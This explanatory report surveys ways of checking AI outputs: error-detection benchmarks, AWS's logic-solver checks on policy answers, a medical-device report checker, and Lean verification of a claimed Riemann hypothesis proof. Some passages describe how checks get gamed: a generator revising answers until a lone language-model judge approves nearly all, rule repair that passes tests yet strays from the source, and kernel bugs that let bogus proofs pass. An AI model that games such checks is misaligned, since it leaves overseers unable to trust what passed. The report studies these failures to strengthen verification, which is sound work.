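GPT-5 Mini had a weak score, but its definite verdicts were more reliable than GPT-5.4's. It achieved this by declining to judge more than half the passages. That could suit a review process where people have time to check the passages it leaves undecided.

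A reviewer that rewrites a report also has to locate the exact error and correct it, which was harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% for locating errors in English and GPT-5.4 scored 43%, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and correct text marked as false. Of the errors they located, Gemini corrected 86% and GPT-5.4 corrected 64%.

The models did even worse with records of AI agents at work. The planted errors included invented premises, wrong inputs to a tool and misreadings of a tool's output. A research agent can easily misread a search result in this way. The best scores were 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, and in Chinese GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing.

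When Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search results, the models became better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in the passages. Search results generally helped more than letting the models reason at length, though a weak model with search could still do worse than a strong one without it. Training two models on examples of planted errors also raised their scores, but made them worse at finding errors in other English and agent test sets.

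These figures are only a rough guide to how Critique performs. The fourteen models did not include Claude or any of the strongest systems of late 2026. Half the test passages contained an error, a much higher share than a checker would find in good reports. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, although models that did well on HALUCHECK tended to be good at finding natural errors too.

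### Businesses that check one AI with another

People already cross-check AI outputs by hand, often without giving the checking AI any sources. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, describes a survey by the research company GWI, which found that UK business leaders were using one AI to check the facts in another's output. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

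A survey by Databox, which sells business analytics software, found that 37% of business users had checked an AI's answer in the previous 30 days by putting the same question to a different AI. This was the most common way of verifying an answer. Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data.

Asking a second model can reveal that something is wrong, because two different revenue figures for the same year cannot both be right. Databox therefore goes a little too far in dismissing the practice as a second guess. Two matching figures are weaker evidence, because models from different makers often share errors, and a user who stops there has still not checked the figure against the company's accounts.

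## Checking answers against company rules with a logic solver: Amazon's ARc

People often ask a company's chatbot about the company's own rules, such as who gets a refund or qualifies for parental leave. The right answers follow from a written policy, so a symbolic checker can test the chatbot's answer once someone has translated both the policy and the answer into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a product that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call ARc, and measure how well it works.

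ARc has two stages. In the first, done once for each policy, language models convert the document into logical rules, which people can then inspect and test. In the second, done for every chatbot answer, language models translate the answer into logic, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether it follows from the rules.

### From a policy document to logical rules

Bayless and colleagues explain the method with a short policy on park admission. Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but anyone who gets a discount also pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, which the park sells in packs of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1. Visitors who use credits get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

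A language model reads the policy in pieces. For each piece it defines variables, such as "isLowSeason", and writes rules that connect them. One of the park's rules looks like this in SMT-LIB, the solvers' input language:

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

Each operator comes before the things it applies to, so the rule means "if it is low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee". If a rule has a syntax error, the program sends it back to the model to fix.

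The program then merges the pieces and combines variables that have similar descriptions. Otherwise, a rule about "length of service" might never connect with a rule about "months employed". One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, far more than a person could easily review.

The method needs rules with a definite condition and outcome. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a sentence too vague to convert.

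Reviewers have several ways to find mistakes in the rules. An automatic check lists unused variables and uses the solver to look for contradictions. Reviewers can also read the rules in plain English, which a program writes from fixed "if ... then ..." templates so that no language model can distort them. To test the rules, they can enter questions and answers whose correct verdict they know, or have the solver generate situations that the rules allow. If the company would never allow one of those situations, a rule is wrong or missing.

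Missing rules are easy to overlook because people fill them in without noticing. Suppose a handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. Most readers would assume that a full-time employee with three months does not qualify. In logic, the rule does not cover that case, so the solver cannot reject a chatbot's claim that this employee qualifies. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends adding a second rule that denies leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less.

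One example in the same guide contains a small error of the kind that reviewers need to catch. The source document requires "12+ months of tenure", but the corrected rule grants leave only for more than 12 months. An employee with exactly 12 months would qualify under the usual reading of the document, but not under the rule.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit the park in low season, and the chatbot says no. Three language models each translate this exchange into premises and a conclusion. The premises are the facts the conclusion depends on: the visitor is a senior, it is low season, and the visitor has $35.40. The conclusion is that the visitor can't enter.

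The solver then compares the three translations. Its confidence score for a claim is the share of translations that logically imply it, so differences in wording don't matter. If two models conclude that the visitor cannot enter and the third concludes the opposite, the two claims score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc judges a claim only if all three translations support it.

The three models can agree on a wrong translation into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the translation step "may contain errors", and that vague variable descriptions make them more likely. For example, if the description of "tenureMonths" does not mention converting years to months, a model may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24. If all three models made this mistake, the confidence score would still be 100%.

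Once the translations agree, the solver checks whether the rules, the premises and the conclusion can all be true together. It then repeats the check with the conclusion negated. If only the first combination is possible, the conclusion must be true, and if only the second is possible, it must be false. If both are possible, the answer depends on something it does not mention. If neither is possible, the premises contradict the rules or each other.

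The table shows the possible verdicts for a policy under which full-time employees qualify for parental leave after more than 12 months, and nobody else does.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | "You work full-time and have been here 18 months, so you qualify." |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "You work full-time and have been here three months, so you qualify." |
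| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You have been here 18 months, so you qualify." |
| Impossible | The premises cannot all be true under the rules | "You work both full-time and part-time, so you qualify." |
| Ambiguous | The translations disagree | "Yes, they can take leave." |
| No translation | The policy has no variables for the text | "It will rain tomorrow." |

A seventh verdict, "too complex", means that the text or its translation is too long to process. Only "valid" counts as approval.

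### The $35.34 ticket

The chatbot's answer about the park looks right at first. The low-season fee is $37.50, and the 40% senior discount reduces it to $22.50. The processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the visitor has.

Using credits changes the result, even though it reduces the discount to 25%. The fee after the discount is then $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee. Credits can cover at most half of this, about $19.06, and they come in packs of five, so the visitor can use 15. Those 15 credits cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay in cash. The visitor spends $32.125 before tax and $35.34 after tax, with six cents to spare. With only ten credits, the total would be $37.54.

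The solver returned the case with 15 credits as a counterexample, along with the case without credits, where the chatbot is right, so the verdict was "satisfiable". Most people would call the answer wrong, because the visitor can buy credits. ARc instead treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, because its simple form of logic cannot directly express "there is some number of credits that would be enough". It does not approve the answer whether the verdict is "satisfiable" or wrong.

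Bayless and colleagues also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer. Both approved it. They rejected credits because the discount was smaller, but didn't calculate the total. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do the full calculation.

The solver's result still depends on how ARc translated the policy, and only the park can say whether that translation matches what it meant. ARc applied the 10% tax to everything the visitor spends, including the price of the credits. If "final expense" instead means the full admission fee of $38.125, the tax is $3.81, the total is $35.94, and the chatbot is right.

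### What the main test measured

For the main test, Bayless and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, with answers that hold only under certain conditions. Nobody vetted the rules for this test, which had 349 right answers and 173 answers that a checker should reject. The researchers created most of the second group by altering right answers. Of these, 103 had the wrong conditions, 52 lacked a necessary condition and 4 contradicted themselves. The other 14 answered questions that the documents do not settle.

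The table compares ARc with language models that judged the answers directly. It also includes RefChecker, which checks an answer claim by claim, and the earlier neuro-symbolic system Logic-LM. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 15.6% | 2.5% | 99.2% | 7.4% |
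| ARc, two of three agree | 20.3% | 4.0% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| ARc, one translation | 31.7% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 6.2% |
| Three-model judge, unanimous | 29.0% | 5.0% | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 53.5% | 15.6% | 94.8% | 12.6% |
| Logic-LM | 20.2% | 7.7% | 97.4% | 15.9% |
| RefChecker | 87.6% | 47.2% | 84.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers' main measure is soundness, which is one minus the share of decisions that were false acceptances. They set a target of 99%. The counts add up to 1,566 decisions, three for each answer. ARc made 13 false acceptances, so its soundness was 99.2%. It could have made two more and still met the target.

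This measure gives a high score to a checker that rarely approves anything. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100%, and even one that approved every answer would score 67%, because only a third of the answers were wrong. The score also rises when the generator makes fewer mistakes. If one answer in ten were wrong, a checker that approved a tenth of the wrong answers would score 99%.

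With a single translation, ARc approved 332 right answers and 22 wrong ones, so 6.2% of its approvals were wrong. When three translations had to agree, it approved 163 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so 7.4% of its 176 approvals were wrong. Requiring agreement reduced the number of approvals but did not make an approved answer more likely to be right, although the difference between the two error rates could easily be chance.

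The modest drop from 22 to 13 also suggests that many of the errors have a common cause that affects every translation, such as a wrong rule in the policy.

These shares of wrong approvals are high partly because a third of the test answers were wrong. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were wrong, ARc at these rates would approve about 143 answers, including two or three wrong ones. That means 1.8% of its approvals would be wrong, compared with 1.9% for the three-model judge and 1.5% for ARc with one translation. Its yield would be only 14%, compared with 27% for the judge and 29% for ARc with one translation.

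ARc with one translation did better than the three-model judge on every measure. This is the best evidence here that the logic helps, but the differences are small, and part of the benefit may come from restating the policy as explicit rules. When the three-model judge used ARc's rules instead of the original document, its false acceptances fell from 26 to 18 without a solver, but it also approved fewer right answers.

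### When low recall is worth accepting

ARc approved 15.6% of the right answers, a measure called recall. Bayless and colleagues accept this because, they argue, approving a wrong answer in regulated fields such as finance and health care is far worse than rejecting a right one. The generator can still revise a rejected answer, or an expert can review it. Users who want more approvals can lower the required agreement between translations.

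When the chatbot is wrong less often, this caution leads to more needless rejections for each error prevented. In the main test, requiring three translations to agree prevented 9 false acceptances but rejected 169 more correct answers, or about 19 for each error prevented. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same rates would mean about 84. An insurer might accept that many before telling a patient that it will pay for an operation, but it would be too many for most customer questions, especially if a person has to review every rejected answer.

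The advertised figure of 99% also needs careful interpretation. AWS announced the product's launch in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In a later announcement, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), AWS promised up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In the main test, ARc approved less than a sixth of the correct responses, and 42.7% of all its decisions were right.

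AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains the difference. The 99% is the share of verdicts that are correct when the translation from ordinary language is unambiguous, so it excludes cases where the translations disagree, which account for much of the task's difficulty.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The documents in the main test were short and self-contained, so Bayless and colleagues also tested ARc on a more complicated one, the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They compared the language models' unedited rules with a version that people had revised. The 62 test items included sentences from the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and questions and answers written by three people.

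| Rules | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Without human vetting | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |
| With human vetting | 20 of 44 (45.5%) | 0 of 18 |

The paper gives the rate of wrong answers approved without vetting as 8.7%, but its own counts give 11.1%.

The revision took several person-hours. It improved both figures, whereas requiring more agreement between translations improves one and worsens the other. But the researchers held out only about a third of the test items, and the reviewers ran some of the others while revising the rules, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller. There were also only 18 wrong answers, so even after accepting none of them, the system could have a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 15%.

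One test item exposed a contradiction in the rules. A passenger's flight had operated, but the passenger had not travelled because the airline had denied them boarding. The answer was that they could get a refund. ARc returned "impossible" and listed two rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

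Both rules apply to this passenger, and they cannot both be true. The airline's document states the general rule first and lists the exceptions in a later section. The language model translated the general rule into logic without its exceptions, a mistake it made repeatedly. The fix is to limit the general rule to passengers to whom no exception applies.

The separate verdict for impossible premises matters here because every conclusion follows logically from a contradiction. A solver that tested only whether the conclusion followed would have approved both the answer that this passenger gets a refund and the opposite answer.

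Vetting also revealed gaps in the policy. One rule covers a death before the day of travel but is unclear about a death on that day. Another offers a possible refund if departure is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim it. A language model can pick an interpretation, but only the airline has the authority to decide. The airline can then reuse its decision for every later answer, which spreads the hours of vetting over many answers.

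### Revising an answer until it passes

ARc's feedback can also help the generator improve a rejected answer. In the park example, the two cases the solver found show that the answer depends on credits. The chatbot could revise its answer to "$35.40 is not enough if you don't buy credits", which is valid. This answer still doesn't tell the visitor how to get in, so a valid answer is not always the most helpful one.

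Bayless and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses. After three rounds of revision, the share of answers that ARc judged valid rose from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the increase came from the generator adding a missing condition to answers that ARc had judged "satisfiable". But ARc also judged the revised answers, so the result does not show how many were right.

Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to get past the checker. The researchers measured this on the ConditionalQA answers by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise each rejected answer up to ten times, using feedback from one checker at a time. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source document.

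| Checker giving the feedback | Approved at the start | After one revision | After up to ten revisions | Unanswerable questions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three-model judge | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |

The single judge eventually approved 99.8% of answers, including an answer to each of the 14 unanswerable questions. The paper counts these approvals as errors, though some may have been reasonable, because a revised answer might have stated only that the document does not settle the question. Even so, a checker that approves nearly every answer provides almost no protection.

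ARc probably resisted better because rewording the answer cannot fix some problems. If the policy has no variable for a topic, ARc still cannot translate a revised answer about that topic. Bayless and colleagues found that ARc's feedback was less useful in such cases, because the policy's rules and variables needed changing rather than the answer.

The researchers also had other checkers judge the final answers, and ARc again had the highest soundness, largely because it approved so few answers. The paper's percentages imply that two other checkers rejected 26% and 43% of the answers ARc had approved after revision, and 19% and 44% of those the single judge had approved. By this measure, ARc's approvals were no more reliable than the single judge's. But both checkers also reject many right answers, so this is weak evidence against ARc.

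AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a limit of two to five revisions. If the answer still fails, the application can show a standard message or return the best attempt with a warning. Returning the best attempt lets an unapproved answer reach the user, so a company that needs a strict validation checkpoint should show the standard message.

### What the product leaves unchecked

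A verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the checker might mark this valid. The product lists the parts it could not translate, and the application has to check that list.

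AWS's integration guide also treats some answers more leniently than the researchers' test did. In the test, an answer with no translation counted as rejected. In the guide, AWS assumes that such an answer is off-topic and suggests either showing it without this check or using another filter. The guide's sample code also counts an answer as valid overall if it has one valid claim and other claims that ARc couldn't translate. A company that follows this advice cannot expect the false-acceptance rate that Bayless and colleagues measured.

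The product returns verdicts but does not block answers, so the application must decide what to do with each answer. Developers can also skip the check by accident. Some ways of calling the service require them to mark the text that needs checking. If the marks are missing, the request succeeds without an error message and the answer goes unchecked. AWS advises developers to confirm in each response that the check ran.

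The product also has practical limits. It supports only US English and can check only complete answers, so an application cannot check a response while the model is still writing it. In the researchers' version, a check took 5 to 15 seconds on average. Source documents can have at most 50,000 characters, although users can split a longer document and merge the resulting rules. Exponents and irrational numbers can make the solver run out of time.

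The checks apply to text, not to an AI agent's actions. AWS released a preview of a separate service for agents, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Greenlight uses mathematical proofs to keep agents within rules that a company sets.

### Tools for refining the rules

The checks depend on the quality of the rules, so AWS has added several tools to make the rules easier to vet. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a tool that writes test questions and answers from the policy document. Since February 2026, reviewers have been able to trace each rule and variable back to passages in the source, so a lawyer or HR specialist can check them without reading formal logic. A fidelity report scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately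 they represent it.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced two further tools in June. The first repairs rules. It uses the source document and the company's tests to propose changes, then simulates their effect on the tests. If a test still fails, it revises the proposal and tries again. A person then accepts or discards the result.

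The second tool repairs the descriptions that guide translation. If a policy contains both "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", the translating models may use different names for the same fact, so the tool proposes merging them. It also looks for confusing names such as "timelyReportingNotFeasible". To express that timely reporting is feasible, a model has to negate a name that already contains a negation, and models often drop one of the negations.

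Automatic repair can produce a rule that passes every test but still departs from the source document. AWS warns about this in its explanation of the tools and recommends comparing fidelity scores before and after each change.

AWS's demonstration shows how such an error could arise. A policy wrongly approved parental leave for a part-time employee with eight months of service. The tool deleted the rule that granted leave after six months and added one that denies leave to part-time employees. All four tests then passed. But unless another rule grants leave to full-time employees, the policy no longer establishes that any of them qualify. ARc would then stop approving correct answers to full-time employees. To notice this, the company would need a test with an eligible full-time employee.

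## Checking reports on damaged medical devices: HAIMEDA

ARc checks answers against a policy, which consists largely of rules. A report on a damaged medical device is mostly prose, and few of its sentences can be expressed in logic. HAIMEDA (Hybrid AI for Medical Device Assessment) drafts such reports and checks them partly with exact rules and partly with estimates. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes the system, which Sigloch built at the University of Bamberg together with a practising assessor.

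The assessor writes for insurers, courts and public authorities. Sigloch (2025) explains in *Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains* that insurers usually pay for sudden damage but not for wear, and that an owner who neglected a duty can lose all cover. A false statement about maintenance could therefore decide a claim.

Confidentiality duties and contracts bar the assessor, who is also a sworn expert witness, from sending case files to an outside AI service, so everything runs on a local computer with one powerful graphics card. The generator is a German version of the small open model Llama 3 8B, which Sigloch trained further on 899 of the assessor's earlier reports. It writes one chapter at a time, because a whole report is too long for it.

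Suppose a burst pipe has damaged a hospital's ultrasound scanner, and the model's draft contains two errors. It gives the serial number as BF-1HTJO, ending in the letter O, but the record has BF-1HTJ0, ending in a zero. It also includes an invented sentence, "The hospital had the scanner serviced at the prescribed intervals."

### Checking the record before the model writes

HAIMEDA's first check takes place before the model writes anything. A program tests simple conditions on the assessor's input, such as whether it includes a serial number, and then applies rules that combine the results. Before the model describes the damage, for example, the input must satisfy this rule:

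(device type AND serial number AND category) OR (category AND damage description AND party involved)

The program uses a method from logic called a tableau, which splits a rule into its alternatives and follows each one as a separate branch. If the serial number is missing, the branch that requires it fails, but the other can still succeed. The program stops the process only if both fail.

If the input contains a safety-critical word, the record must also include the type of failure and a regulatory risk category. Missing required information blocks the draft, while smaller gaps only produce a warning. The rules are in a configuration file, so a developer can adapt them to another kind of chapter without rewriting the program.

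For rules this simple, the method always correctly determines whether the input satisfies them. It cannot check whether the entries are true, and it finds a contradiction only if somebody has written a rule for it. If the assessor had typed the letter O into the record, every later check would treat the wrong serial number as correct.

In the example, the record is complete and correct, so the model may start writing. Both errors arise afterwards.

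### Matching serial numbers, dates and amounts

Once the draft is written, a program searches both the record and the draft for dates, numbers and identifiers. It recognises them by their patterns and stores each in several forms, so that a change of format does not count as an error. Sigloch and Benzmüller use the serial number above as an example, along with a date written as 2024-11-03 in the record and 03.11.2024 in the draft. The program accepts the date but flags the mismatch in the serial number, which a person could easily overlook.

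The comparison covers both items that appear only in the draft, which may be invented, and items that appear only in the record, which may have been left out of the draft by mistake.

This check gives the same result every time, but it can still miss errors. If no pattern matches a serial number in the draft, the program never compares that number with the record. The check may also miss correct values in the wrong place. For example, if a draft swapped the dates of purchase and damage, both dates would still appear in the record.

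The invented sentence about servicing contains no date, number or identifier, so this check has nothing to compare.

### Comparing sentences by meaning

HAIMEDA compares longer statements in the draft with those in the record by similarity of meaning, using five measures. For some of these, a small neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The other measures count shared words, giving more weight to rare or technical ones.

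A weighted combination of the five measures gives a statement's similarity score, and how closely the measures agree gives its confidence score. By default, a statement counts as supported if its similarity is above 45% and its confidence is above 40%.

These percentages are not probabilities that a statement is true. One of the measures, for example, is

100 × (1 − d/2),

where d is the distance between two embeddings that have been scaled to length 1. Identical embeddings score 100% and opposite ones 0%. Two embeddings at right angles, which usually means that the sentences have little in common, are √2 apart and still score 29%.

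If the record doesn't mention maintenance, the program will probably find no good match for the invented sentence and flag it. But the record might contain the sentence, "The hospital could not show that it had the scanner serviced at the prescribed intervals." The two sentences share a topic and most of their words, so the invented one could pass even though the record casts doubt on it. A logic solver could distinguish the two claims, but only after someone had translated them correctly into logic.

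Sigloch and Benzmüller found that the model often invents statements by repeating a stock phrase it learned from old reports, which is typical of that type of chapter but wrong for the new case. Other invented statements add background that the record does not contain, or include a slightly altered identifier.

### How corrections reach the assessor

The results appear as coloured text in the editor. Green marks items the program classifies as correct, violet marks those it has replaced automatically, and red marks those that may be false and need a decision. The assessor can click on an item to choose an alternative or remove it. A list below the chapter shows what the draft left out.

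The altered serial number would appear in violet or red, with the recorded number available as the correction. If the similarity check flags the sentence about servicing, the assessor has to find evidence for it or delete it. Automatic replacements can be wrong, so the system also keeps the original wording.

HAIMEDA also calculates an overall score for each chapter, in which a date or an identifier has a weight of 0.5 and a statement 0.2. If a chapter contains a total of four dates and identifiers and 20 statements, and only the serial number is wrong, the score is (3 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2), or 92%. A chapter can therefore score high despite an error that makes the report describe the wrong device, so the assessor has to look at the individual marks.

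### What the tests found

Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component in 100 runs. They took correct statements from real reports and altered values or inserted plausible false statements. They removed important information from other examples. People had established the correct verdicts by comparing the test material with the source documents.

| What the component checks | False content detected | Missing content detected |
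|---|---|---|
| Input, before generation | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Short phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The 100% result for the input check shows that the program applied its rules correctly, but not that the rules cover everything a report needs.

More surprisingly, exact matching missed 17% of the false dates, numbers and identifiers. Sigloch attributes this to gaps in the patterns and expects that better patterns could bring detection close to 100%. That is plausible, because developers can add a pattern for each missed format. Adding patterns would not fix the similarity check, because a false statement may be close in meaning to a true one.

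The figures are also imprecise. If all 100 runs of the statement check contained an invention, the true miss rate could be from about 20% to 37%. The range would be wider if some runs tested correct or missing statements instead.

The correct statements served as controls, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how much unnecessary work the marks create. If only a few statements in a report are false, even a modest false-alarm rate could mean that most of the marked statements are correct. A stricter threshold would catch more invented statements but also raise more false alarms. The researchers did not systematically compare the available settings.

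The researchers planted all the errors, and the model's own mistakes may be harder to catch if they closely imitate the old reports.

### What the assessor still has to do

The program misses 28% of invented statements, so the assessor must still read every sentence before signing the report, not just the marked passages. If a draft contains five invented statements and the program has an independent 72% chance of catching each one, it catches all five only 19% of the time. The assessor must also compare the draft with the record to find omissions, because the program misses 35% of them and reading the draft alone would not reveal them.

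The recorded working times reflect this. The assessor completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three of similar scope without it.

| Task, average per report | Without HAIMEDA | With HAIMEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Research in documents | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Final review | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours |

Total time fell by 30%, although the final review took twice as long. The total excludes inspections of the device and conversations with the people involved, so the percentage saved on a whole case is smaller. It also excludes 2.25 hours of training, which is less than the time saved on one report. With only six reports and one assessor, ordinary differences between cases could explain part of the saving.

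The comparison measures the value of the whole system, including the drafting and the search through old reports. It does not show what the checks contribute, because the researchers did not test HAIMEDA without them. The checks may have shortened the review by pointing to errors, or lengthened it with false alarms.

The researchers also did not test whether the assessor becomes less careful over time. People can come to trust automated systems too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In a report like this one, a false sentence without a red mark might then get less attention than it would in a draft that no program had checked. The researchers rely on the coloured corrections and the compulsory human sign-off to prevent this, and they say that only long-term studies could show whether these are enough.

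### Developing the system with one user

Sigloch developed HAIMEDA between November 2024 and June 2025 in eleven cycles of building, testing and revision. Its only user was the assessor, Walter Sigloch, who set the requirements, supplied the old reports and tried out the modules as they were finished. This kept the system close to the real work, but it also means no independent user has evaluated it.

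An early version of the check on the draft used the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 to compare dates and other items. The solvers could handle only a limited amount of text at a time. Each additional date format made the formal statements longer, and they became hard to read and debug. Sigloch replaced the solvers with pattern matching and the similarity check. Checking whether two serial numbers match doesn't require logical reasoning, so the solvers had added complexity without much benefit.

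Training the generator was also difficult. After the first round, its error on test data had fallen by 76%, but it usually wrote a chapter title and then stopped. Later versions wrote whole chapters, but the merged model that Sigloch finally used to write them invented more when its word choices were set to be least random. Further training hardly improved accuracy overall. On the same tests, the trained model's hallucination rate differed from the original's by only 6%, and Sigloch and Benzmüller conclude that the main benefit was a more professional style.

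The assessor rated the matching of dates, numbers and identifiers 4.5 out of 5 and the statement check 2.5. The whole system scored 62.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, slightly below the average of 68. The assessor needed a long explanation of how the checks worked and found that corrections sometimes took too long. Checking a chapter's statements took 16.6 seconds on average, longer than the 14.2 seconds the model took to write the chapter.

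Sigloch and Benzmüller did not compare the similarity check with a check by a language model. They argue that a model that checks itself has the same biases that caused its errors. That is a reason not to have the generator check its own output, but a different model could run on the same computer without breaching confidentiality. It might recognise that "could not show that it had the scanner serviced" does not support "had the scanner serviced", which a similarity check can easily miss. Sigloch and Benzmüller also leave open whether a larger generator would make fewer errors and whether the method would work for legal or financial documents.

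## A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the meaning of its statement

A damage report is mostly prose that no solver can test, whereas a mathematical proof can be written entirely in a formal language, so that a proof checker can verify every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of this kind for the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was a four-page note but no paper.

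The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and under the hypothesis all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to judging proofs that "Lean has checked", Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It poses four questions:

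- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs?

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library, and human experts review it line by line.

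The library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. In words, the statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

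Compiling the code takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same result.

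Successful compilation still doesn't show which theorem the code proves. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine a symbol so that a theorem with the right name has a different meaning. The community therefore wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof. Two separate programs confirmed that this statement was identical to the one in Alpöge's code. One was Lean's *Comparator*, which judges proofs from untrusted authors, and the other was a comparison mode in the proof checker con-leche.

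An author could also add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and here the list contained only Lean's three standard ones.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the progress of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The table shows their status at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

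| Check | Result on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors, finished at 16:43 |
| Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | All accepted, about 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes |
| Compare the theorems with the challenge file, using con-leche | All match, 21:19 |
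| Recheck every file with lean4lean, another kernel | All accepted, about 21:55 |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | Statements match, kernels still running |

Some checkers did not reach a result at first. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. A checker that declines a proof has not found an error, just as a logic solver that returns "unknown" has not found a contradiction. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

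### Why one kernel was not enough

Lean code can contain small programs that run during compilation and can interfere with the check. In July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program of this kind make the kernel accept any theorem. The security company Trail of Bits found another bug that let Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that this second bug affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

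The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run code, and have other programs check that data. The export of the Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes.

Using several checkers helps only if they have different flaws. Separately written programs often share some, as Knight and Leveson found in 1986, and Lean's kernels do too. In August, someone used a kernel bug to get a bogus proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, accepted. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker at the time, also accepted the same code.

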